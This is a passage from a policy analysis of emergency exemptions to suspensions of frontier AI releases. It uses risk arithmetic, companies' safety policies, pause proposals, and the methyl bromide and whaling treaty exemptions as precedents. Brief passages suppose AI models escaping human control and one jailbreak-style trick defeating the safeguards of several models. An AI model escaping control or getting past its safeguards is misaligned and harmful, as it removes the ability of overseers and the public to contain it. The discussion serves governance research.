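Officials cannot tell whether a 14-day exemption will last until normal access returns unless they know when that will be. Laws on stopping AI seldom help. Perez surveyed 40 governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specifies when operation may resume. He notes that current laws have almost no provisions for staged returns like that of Anthropic's models.

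International agreements have a similar gap. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke examined specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. He considers a fixed time limit followed by a vote on extension, which is easy to verify and has good precedents. But interested parties would know when to press for the decision they want, and AI developers who expected no extension could spend the time preparing to speed up.

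The same is true of an exemption, on a smaller scale. A known renewal date gives a developer and its customers time to organise their lobbying, which is another reason to publish the evidence for each renewal and limit the number of renewals. A suspension with no end date adds to the pressure to renew, because every applicant can truthfully say the wait might last for ever. If the suspension instead states which tests a model must pass to return and when the authority must decide, officials can weigh the need for a renewal against a known wait.

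If the authority extends the suspension, existing exemptions should keep their original end dates. They should end sooner if the emergency is over, a released model can do the work, or tests reveal a danger that nobody had considered. The hospital no longer needs an exemption once the model passes full review. If the model fails, the authority should reconsider the exemption immediately, even if it has not yet expired, because it was based on a risk estimate that is now out of date.

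## How many exceptions a suspension can bear

An authority can judge each exemption request sensibly and still undo a suspension, because it decides requests one at a time while the risks add up. One hospital's exemption may add almost nothing to the danger, but a hundred such exemptions could bring back much of the risk that the suspension removed.

### Ten releases and three exceptions

Suppose developers have ten models ready when a suspension begins, and each release would carry an independent 5% chance of causing a serious incident. If all ten came out, the chance of at least one incident would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the authority exempts three, the chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Exempting 30% of the releases therefore leaves about 36% of the risk.

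The share of risk that remains exceeds 30% because an extra release adds less risk when an incident is already likely. This effect is small for fairly safe models and large for dangerous ones. If each release carried a 1% chance of an incident, exempting three of ten releases would leave 31% of the risk. At 20% each, it would leave 55%.

The calculation treats the other seven models as if developers would never release them. A suspension only delays them, so its benefit depends on how much safer they become in the meantime. If better safeguards cut the chance per release from 5% to 2%, a suspension with no exceptions reduces the overall chance from 40% to 18%. With three exceptions, it falls only to 26%, so the exceptions remove a third of the benefit.

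Restricting access can matter more than reducing the number of exceptions. If vetting users cuts the risk of each exempted release to 1%, three restricted releases carry a combined risk of about 3%, which is less than that of a single general release. But emergency requests tend to favor riskier models, because defenders want the model that is best at finding software flaws and outbreak teams want the one that knows the most biology. If the three exempted models carry a 10% risk each and the other seven 5% each, releasing those three to everyone carries 55% of the risk of releasing all ten.

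The risks are also unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar safeguards, so a trick that defeats one model may defeat several. In the extreme case, the only risk is a 5% chance of a flaw that all ten models share. The ten releases together carry a 5% risk, and a single exemption keeps all of it. In a middle case, there is a 2.5% chance of a shared flaw and a separate 2.5% chance of an incident with each model. A single exemption then keeps a fifth of the total risk, compared with an eighth when the risks are independent. When risks are linked, the first exemption therefore keeps a larger share of the total risk, and later ones add less.

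Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They would apply lighter checks to releases well below the frontier, and a suspension could do the same by excluding such releases. But an extra model does not always add less risk than the one before. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) observe that harms such as bad health advice grow with the number of people exposed, and that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the probability.

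### When most requests are false

Even a good reviewer can grant more false claims than genuine ones if false claims are common. Suppose 100 organisations apply and ten have a genuine emergency. A reviewer who approves 90% of the genuine requests and 20% of the rest will grant nine exemptions correctly and 18 by mistake, so two thirds of the exemptions go to applicants who should not have them.

The table shows what happens if the authority improves one part of this process at a time, and then two together.

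| Change | Genuine requests granted | False requests granted | Share granted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 18 | 67% |
| Two thirds of false applicants never apply | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Reviewer approves only 5% of false requests | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |
| A second, equally good reviewer must agree | 8.1 | 3.6 | 31% |
| Fewer false applicants and a 5% approval rate | 9 | 1.5 | 14% |

The row for the second reviewer is optimistic because it is calculated as if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. Reviewers who read the same misleading application will often make the same mistake. Discouraging false applicants helps almost as much as using a much better reviewer, and it also shortens the queue.

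Each mistaken exemption adds another set of users, which raises the risk. If every exemption carried a 0.5% chance of a serious incident, the combined risk would be about 4% for the nine genuine exemptions and about 13% for all 27. Most false claimants probably only want a better tool, but someone planning an attack also has a strong reason to invent an emergency.

A cap on exemptions is a poor remedy for weak review. If the authority reviews requests in order of arrival and stops after granting ten, only about three of the ten will be genuine on average. The share could be lower in practice, because a false claimant can prepare its application before the suspension begins, while a hospital cannot know when intruders will break in.

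### The price of an exception

One way to discourage false claims is to attach a penalty to using an exception. Economists have studied this through *escape clauses*, which let a party depart from a commitment in difficult times, usually with a penalty. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann modelled a government that appoints a strict central banker to keep inflation low but can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. The banker holds firm through ordinary shocks. In an extreme shock, the banker gives way just enough that an override would not be worth the penalty, so the government never overrides the banker.

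In 2001 Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade agreements. Governments that promise to keep tariffs low cannot predict when a struggling industry will put them under overwhelming pressure. If they can raise barriers temporarily by paying an agreed cost, they are more willing to sign and less likely to abandon the agreement. By paying, a government also shows the other members that it intends to return to the rules.

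In both models, a party uses the exception when its gain exceeds the cost of doing so. Suppose a developer has ten opportunities a year to release a model early, worth $5 million, $10 million and so on up to $50 million. If exceptions are free, it releases early all ten times. If each exception costs $35 million, it does so three times. If an exception costs $60 million but openly breaking the rule costs only $42 million in fines and lost trust, the developer never asks for an exception and breaks the rule twice. Those two releases are worse than exempted ones because they come without vetted users, logs or an end date. The price of an exception should therefore be higher than the gain from an ordinary commercial opportunity and lower than the cost of an open breach, so raising the penalty for a breach allows a higher price.

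The theory fits the American energy exemptions. Officials lose nothing when they issue another fuel waiver or order the Campbell plant to stay open, and they kept renewing both.

For AI, charging for exemptions cannot replace proof of need. A developer gains mainly money from early release, but the reason to grant an exemption is to prevent harm to other people. An auction would give exemptions to the models with the most valuable customers. The price should discourage opportunistic applications, and applicants would still have to satisfy the benefit-risk rule. The developer should pay it, not the hospital, which has no spare money to prove that its request is sincere.

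A flat *fee* is simple, but it would be trivial for the largest developers and prohibitive for small ones. The authority could instead take the developer's profits from the exempted use, so that developers don't make money from emergencies.

*Disclosure* puts little burden on an honest applicant. If a developer has to publish its evidence and safety tests, with security details removed, a weak claim becomes embarrassing. However, EPA publishes its reasons for each fuel waiver and keeps issuing waivers, so embarrassment alone is probably too weak a deterrent.

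*A delay to the developer's next release* hurts a large company more than a small one, with no formula needed. A developer that supplies a model for 14 days during the suspension might have to wait 14 days longer than its rivals to release the next one. This removes the lead that rivals worry about. But it has little effect on a company with no new model nearly ready, and it could make a developer refuse to help in a real emergency.

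A refund would reduce that last problem. Suppose the price is worth $50 million and the authority reviews each case afterwards, returning the money or cancelling the delay if it finds the emergency was real. Even if this review were no more accurate than the first, approving 90% of genuine cases and 20% of false ones, the expected price would be $5 million for a genuine case and $40 million for a false one. The later review should be more accurate, since by then the authority can see what happened.

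### How one exception leads to another

An exemption for one developer also changes what its rivals will do. Suppose five developers have voluntarily held back their models, and one makes an exception and releases its own. Of the other four, one will release its model once one rival has, another once two have, another once three have and the last once four have. The single exception then ends the suspension, because each release triggers the next. If the first of those four would instead wait for two rivals, none of them would release. So the number of exceptions that a voluntary suspension can bear may depend on how many rivals one company will wait for.

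Under a legal suspension, a developer whose rival has received an exemption must apply for its own before releasing a model. Each exemption could make the next application look safer, because the decision-maker measures added risk against the models that people can already get. To prevent this, the decision-maker should count an exempted model as available only if an attacker could use it. Published weights meet that test, unlike a hosted model with ten vetted users, so a single exemption to publish weights could remove the case for suspending any model of similar ability.

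Several companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies, the voluntary documents that set out how they test and protect their models. According to Williams and colleagues, 13 organisations had such a policy by October 2025, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) considered risk relative to competitors' models, though some referred to it only indirectly. Meta's policy, for example, sets its thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival had a comparable one.

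Anthropic's 2023 policy included something close to an emergency exemption. It allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting governments. Thirteen months later the company broadened the exemption to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions on these grounds, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

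Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The original version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and firmly commits the company to delay in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes that lead is significant. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

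The policy contains no promise to delay when a careless rival has a comparable model. If a government exempted such a rival from a suspension, Anthropic could conclude that it had lost its lead and that its promise no longer applied. The company argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, although Anthropic also writes that the situation has not yet arisen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments".

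The written promises don't fully show how the company behaves. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in November it delayed training and held back new models though no rival did the same. The Straits Times reports that the training delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, attaches stricter conditions to its clause. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A restricted release with strong safeguards should not trigger this clause, which is another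 reason to attach conditions to exemptions. The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after one of its models came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such clauses reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not yet tell whether its own model had passed a danger threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's. Even an accurate comparison could mislead, because an attacker might not know about the rival's weaker model, might find it hard to switch, or might combine the two. The brief also describes a predicted "race to the bottom", based on companies' incentives rather than their past behavior, in which the least responsible company sets the standard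 for everyone.

Amodei describes an opposite effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He relies on his own experience, and he accepts that commercial pressure to cut corners is very real. Competition for staff may spread good practices, but it works too slowly to stop rivals from following an exemption within days.

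### A limit on the total

Rival developers can also weaken a suspension without anyone noticing, because each compares its release with the current level of risk, which includes the risk added by earlier releases. If ten developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 4%, the total rises by 48%, though each could call its own contribution small. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. The authority can avoid it by measuring every exemption against the risk on the first day of the suspension and limiting the combined increase.

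In the earlier example, the suspension reduced the chance of a serious incident from 40% to 18%. An authority willing to give up a tenth of that benefit could accept an increase of about 2.2 percentage points. One general release at the original 5% risk would add 2.5 points, which exceeds that limit. The limit would allow two restricted releases that each add a 1% risk, or 27 that each add 0.1%.

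Nobody could measure a 0.1% risk in a few days, so the authority would have to use rough categories. It might count hosted access by one vetted organisation as one point and access by a whole industry as many more. It should also reserve some of the total for the last weeks of the suspension. If the points ran out, the authority would have to raise the total publicly, and everyone could see that the suspension had become weaker. Stelling and colleagues argue for explicit limits on risk partly because such limits make weakening visible. All 12 companies they studied scored below 25% on defining such a limit, so the authority would probably have to set it itself.

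### The case for allowing none

For the most dangerous systems, even a small number of exceptions may be too many. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a worldwide halt to frontier AI until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe, which could take decades. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI much more capable than people to cause human extinction by default.

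Someone who accepts this danger can make a strong argument against any emergency exemption. If a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 800,000. An ordinary epidemic or cyberattack would rarely justify a release at that risk. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 and some epidemics would justify a release, but no test could distinguish the two probabilities. Vetting users does not help much either, because it protects against deliberate misuse. The danger here is that people will lose control of the model itself, which could happen to a responsible hospital as easily as to anyone else.

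An exception also contradicts the reason for the rule. A government that says nobody knows how to control a system cannot easily justify letting a trusted group run it. Other governments would suspect it of using the rule to keep the technology for its friends.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban civilian and military development, possession and use of any AI system above a threshold of computing power, initially 10²⁴ operations. The treaty has no exemption for emergencies. Its article on emergency plans covers how quickly states could stop a dangerous training run or cut off access to a model. An international agency could lift the threshold if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level and more capable AI safely. The agency would also research highly powerful systems itself, so the draft may leave room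 for one permanent exception.

This reasoning is strongest for systems that people might not be able to switch off, and for published weights. It is much weaker for a model like Claude Fable 5, because the government's main worry was misuse by foreign militaries, and limiting who has access reduces that risk.

### Why a rule without exceptions may not last

A government that suspends a finished model during an epidemic would have to tell the public it was withholding something that might save lives. If the law offers no exception, ministers can ignore it, repeal it or decide that the case falls outside it. Any of these could do more damage than an exemption, since a repeal lifts the suspension for every model, and a suspension that officials have ignored once is harder to enforce against companies.

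The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Officials made their first exceptions to the June 2026 directive after 14 days and lifted it after 18. Public pressure may have contributed, but so did Anthropic's repair of the safeguards. The 2025 suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research is a counterexample. NIH refused to consider exceptions for more than a year, and the suspension survived and led to a permanent ban. Staff instead put pressure on the definition of such research, arguing that particular projects did not meet it. However, the tuberculosis researchers it affected have much less political power than hospitals, banks and armed forces, so a suspension of AI models without exceptions would probably face stronger resistance. The international bans on methyl bromide and commercial whaling both included exceptions.

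PauseAI wants an indefinite pause on large general models, but its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a pause without exceptions could keep researchers from learning how to make AI safe before someone indifferent to safety builds a dangerous system. It therefore proposes a way to approve certain training runs. These exceptions are for safety research, which can wait for a proper review, and would not cover urgent needs, such as a hospital that needs a model within a week. PauseAI also warns that the compromise politicians adopt could be worse than no pause, for instance if it bound only one country.

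Competition between countries leads to a similar exception on a larger scale. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Under this proposal, the country would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland's condition for resuming resembles Anthropic's promise to delay only while the company leads. It has the same weakness, because a government that wants to resume can usually find evidence that its rival is racing.

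A suspension could ban the release of a few models absolutely and allow exemptions for the rest. The absolute ban would cover published weights and any model that testers think people might lose control of. Few emergencies would depend on one of those models, so governments would rarely face strong demands to lift the ban. If an emergency did depend on one, the legislature could still change the law by a public vote. Like the override in Lohmann's model, this power would be hard enough to use that a government would use it only in an extreme case. A treaty could make its ban similarly hard to lift by requiring a large majority of its members to agree.

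## Two international bans and their exceptions

Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments phased out the pesticide gas methyl bromide. Exemptions for farmers and food processors shrank from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to zero in 2026. The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s. Japan used an exception for scientific research to keep killing whales, usually hundreds a year, until it left the whaling treaty in 2019.

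### The critical-use test

Farmers inject methyl bromide about two feet into the soil before planting to kill weeds, fungi, insects and roundworms. According to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, 50 to 95% of the gas eventually escapes into the atmosphere. Developed countries had to stop making and importing it by the start of 2005, and developing countries by 2015.

In 1997 the parties to the treaty agreed on a test for exemptions, published as *Decision IX/6* by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. A use is "critical" only if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country can make or import more gas only if it has taken all feasible steps to limit use and emissions and cannot meet the need from existing stocks. It must also show that it is working on alternatives,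 and developed countries must have research programmes to develop them.

The test does not mention urgency. At the same meeting, the parties adopted a separate rule for emergencies, *Decision IX/7*. It lets a country use up to 20 tonnes in response to "an emergency event" after notifying the Ozone Secretariat, without prior approval. The Secretariat and the treaty's expert panel then assess the use against the critical-use criteria, and the next meeting of the parties can give guidance for future cases, including on whether 20 tonnes is the right amount. The decision does not define an emergency event or limit how many a country can declare. Because the allowance is fixed while critical-use exemptions have shrunk, it went from about 0.1% of the exemptions for 2005 to more than five times those for 2024.

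### A three-year round

A notice in the Federal Register (2015) describes one round of critical-use exemptions. EPA invited applications for 2016 in May 2013. Growers sent data on their use of the gas, the alternatives they had considered and their research. EPA assessed the applications and consulted the Department of Agriculture. The State Department sent the US request to the Secretariat in January 2014. An international committee of specialists asked questions in March and made interim recommendations in May. The parties agreed on the amounts in November 2014, and EPA issued its rule in October 2015. The allowances expired at the end of 2016, and companies could not carry them over.

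Only two American uses, strawberry fields and dry-cured pork, were approved in that round. EPA itself turned down tomato and pepper growers in Michigan and Florida, almond and grape growers in California, and golf-course superintendents, because it found that they had feasible alternatives. In 1990 it had approved nearly every repeat request for long-running pesticide exemptions under national law. EPA was probably stricter with methyl bromide partly because it had to defend each request to foreign experts, who knew how growers elsewhere managed without the gas. By 2014 it could also point to more alternatives.

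The committee judged requests against standard assumptions, such as a maximum dose per hectare and the use of a plastic film that keeps the gas in the soil. It reduced requests for more than these assumptions allowed unless the country could justify the difference, for example by citing a national regulation. This held countries to the same standard and gave them less reason to inflate their requests.

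### From 16,050 tonnes to none

The table adds up the amounts for developed and developing countries in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The panel is the treaty's expert body, and the methyl bromide committee reports to it. The total rose in 2015 because the ban began to apply that year to developing countries, which could then request exemptions.

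| Year | Critical-use exemptions (tonnes) | US share |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 60% |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 77% |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 88% |
| 2014 | 484 | 91% |
| 2015 | 745 | 51% |
| 2016 | 658 | 36% |
| 2017 | 290 | 0% |
| 2020 | 89 | 0% |
| 2023 | 53 | 0% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 0% |

Critics thought the early exemptions were far too generous. The Indian magazine *Down To Earth* (2004) wrote that developed nations had "managed to get extensions" by arguing that they had no economically viable substitute. The parties acknowledged that most uses had feasible alternatives, though not always in the applicants' circumstances, and described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision Ex.II/1*).

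The American figures support the critics. In 2003 and 2004 the treaty had limited developed countries to 30% of the methyl bromide they made and imported in 1991. In 2005, the first year of the ban, American companies made or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses, again about 30% of the 1991 level. They began that year with 12,994 tonnes in stock, more than the whole American exemption of 9,553 tonnes, although the test allows new production only when stocks are insufficient. The panel partly defends such stocks on the grounds that they are private property, so the growers who need the gas may not be able to get it, and that trade requires some reserve.

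The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged EPA's rule in court. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions were political commitments, which American courts could not enforce. The main check on the United States was therefore that it had to request exemptions again every year.

### Rules or substitutes

Expert review directly explains little of the decline, which came mostly from countries requesting less. From 2005 to 2014, developed countries requested about 69,200 tonnes in total, and the parties approved about 59,400, or 86%. Annual requests fell by 97% over the same period.

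Substitutes are the most obvious reason exemptions declined. EPA attributed its smaller request for 2009 to "the introduction of alternatives into the marketplace and other factors" (EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*). Tobacco, ginger, pistachios and golf courses all dropped off the American list over the years, and EPA's *List of Critical Uses* notes that many users had switched. But the decline overstates the switch to substitutes, because some users were drawing on old stocks. American stocks fell from 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004 to 158 at the end of 2014.

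Countries with similar crops also moved at different speeds. Spain's exemption for strawberry fruit fell from 556 tonnes in 2005 to almost none in 2007, while American strawberry growers had 2,053 tonnes in 2005 and still had 232 in 2016. Soils, pests and local pesticide rules differ, but the United States evidently took much longer to accept substitutes that Spain found good enough. The rules allowed this because each country judged for itself whether losing the gas would disrupt its market, and the expert panel was not responsible for checking that judgment.

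Ten years of research into alternatives did not produce an end date for the last exemption. It covered a grower on Prince Edward Island in Canada who used methyl bromide to produce strawberry runners, the young plants that other growers buy. The provincial government did not allow the main alternative, a fumigant called chloropicrin, on its own because it might contaminate groundwater, although the permitted methyl bromide mixture already contained it and annual tests since 2015 had never detected it. Canada had a research programme, as the rules required, yet the exemption stayed at about 5.3 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2020. It fell substantially only once the government had a plan to reduce its requests to zero. The parties allowed 2.85 tonnes for 2025 after Canada committed to making no request for 2026 (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*). The research made that commitment easier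 to keep, since the grower could move to indoor production without soil.

### The use nobody capped

The treaty also excludes quarantine and pre-shipment uses from the ban. Anyone can use any amount of methyl bromide to keep foreign pests out of a country, or to treat goods shortly before export when official rules require it. In 2004 the campaign group PANNA cited an American estimate that treating wooden packaging could require up to 102,000 tonnes a year, about ten times the amount then used for quarantine.

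The increase never came, but quarantine use continued. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) puts it at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, roughly 2,000 times that year's critical-use exemptions. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has almost stopped falling. The United States is the only country that classifies treating nursery soil as quarantine use, and in 2009 it reported up to 1,476 tonnes for this. Other countries had to seek critical-use exemptions for the same treatment and eventually gave it up.

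### Japan's research whaling

Article VIII of the 1946 whaling treaty contains a much looser exception. It lets a government give its own nationals permits to "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research", as the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* explains. The government also sets the number of whales and the conditions. The Commission's Scientific Committee reviews proposals but can only give advice.

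Japan at first lodged an objection that would have exempted it from the moratorium, then withdrew it under American pressure. Its commercial whaling in the Antarctic ended in 1987, and its first research programme there, JARPA, began the following season. Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales under JARPA over 18 seasons. Under its successor, JARPA II, which began in 2005, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. It killed about 3,600 minke whales in the first eight seasons, but only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan also ran research hunts in the North Pacific. It sold the meat, and the treaty requires governments to process the whales they take for research as far as practicable.

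Australia sued in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether the design and implementation of JARPA II were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", and found by twelve votes to four that they were not. Japan had barely examined whether it could use non-lethal methods, and it could not adequately explain its target of 850. It said it needed to study competition between three species, yet it carried on with almost no data from two of them. The programme had no end date, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers using data from whales killed under JARPA II, nine animals in all. Japan had to revoke its existing permits for the programme, as ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* notes.

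Abdulqawi Yusuf, one of the four dissenting judges, argued that evaluating a research plan was the Scientific Committee's job (Yusuf, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*). He also thought it inconsistent to accept that the activities were scientific research but deny that the permits were for purposes of research. The majority's distinction is defensible, because researchers can do real research and still kill far more whales than it needs. The legal scholars Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Court was too cautious because it judged the programme only by Japan's own objectives. A government can pass that test by writing objectives to fit the hunt it wants.

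The judgment had a limited effect. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) called it a "highly authoritative guide" to Article VIII. Japan cancelled its next Antarctic hunt, but in 2015 it started a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, although an expert panel had advised that it had not demonstrated the need to kill them. Japan also changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction, so that no country could sue it there over marine life without its agreement.

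In 2018 the Commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced its withdrawal that December and left on June 30, 2019. It then resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, with a quota of 383 whales for 2020. Its last research programmes had planned to take more than 600 a year. Japan's departure ended its whaling in the Antarctic, which the judgment had not done, but other countries lost what influence they had over its hunt.

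### How the exceptions compare

| | Critical use of methyl bromide | Emergency use of methyl bromide | Research whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | All parties, on expert advice | The country itself | The country itself |
| Cap | A yearly amount for each country and use | 20 tonnes per emergency | None beyond the number each government sets |
| Outside review | Before the use | After the use | Advice beforehand; one court judgment |
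| Duty to seek alternatives | Yes, including research | Only through the later review | Not in Article VIII, though the Commission asked governments to consider non-lethal methods |

Japan's government issued the whaling permits, set the catch numbers and judged whether its own reasons were valid. A government that exempted its own armed forces from an AI suspension would be in the same position, and so is a company that decides which of its projects count as safety research. The judges in the whaling case looked at facts that an outsider can check: how much the applicant took, why it needed that amount, when it would stop and what results it had produced. An AI authority could ask for the first three before granting access and use the developer's logs to check them later. If an agency said it needed ten analysts for a week and the logs showed 300 accounts in use, the authority could identify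 the discrepancy without deciding what counts as national security.

Speed is the main obstacle, because a suspension of AI releases might be over in 90 days, while the case against Japan took almost four years and a methyl bromide round takes three. The yearly cycle also relied on repetition. Each year the committee started from the last approved amount, and countries were supposed to avoid increases. Exemptions for developed countries fell by about 32% a year on average from 2005 to 2014, a pace that would reduce them by only about 9% in 90 days. An AI authority cannot wait for such a decline, so it would have to set a low total on the first day. The parties to the methyl bromide ban arrived at their total by adding up the requests they had approved, so it was never a ceiling of this kind.

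The 20-tonne emergency allowance is a better model for a short suspension. For example, each of 40 public agencies could give vetted defenders up to 50 user-days of hosted access per emergency, enough for ten engineers for five days, just by notifying the authority. If each agency could do this three times, total use could not exceed 6,000 user-days, a fifteenth of the total for 1,000 users with access throughout a 90-day suspension. Experts would have to review each use within days, since a review on the treaty's timetable might come after the suspension had ended. The limit of three is important because the methyl bromide rule doesn't restrict how many times the allowance can be used.

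A cap of this kind works only if someone can count what it limits. A grower can use a tonne of methyl bromide only once, and American stocks eventually ran down. A developer can similarly count user-days on a hosted model. Nobody could count the copies of published weights, so a cap on how many organisations receive them would soon be meaningless. The treaty requires only countries that apply for exemptions to report their stocks, and the panel thinks that unreported stocks may come to about 1,000 tonnes. An AI suspension should avoid this gap, because if developers had to report copies and internal use only when they sought an exemption, those with the most to hide would not apply. The reports should also cover uses that the suspension excludes, so that the authority would notice if ordinary work started being reported as safety research.

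The duty to work on alternatives needs more adjustment. A hospital with intruders in its network cannot run a research programme during a 14-day exemption. The developer is better placed to meet the duty, because it can fix the flaws in the safeguards that keep the model from passing full review. Another part of the methyl bromide system would transfer more easily. From 2005, countries with exemptions had to submit what they knew about alternatives to a public database. An AI authority could likewise publish how released models performed on each applicant's kind of task, leaving out security details, so that later applicants could see whether one would meet their needs. The Canadian case suggests setting an end date from the start.

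Neither treaty could stop a government from leaving, and an international AI suspension would have the same weakness. Japan's withdrawal from the whaling convention took about six months to take effect, which is longer than some suspensions would last. Its whalers then stayed in Japanese waters, but a country that left an AI suspension and published a model's weights would affect every country that stayed.
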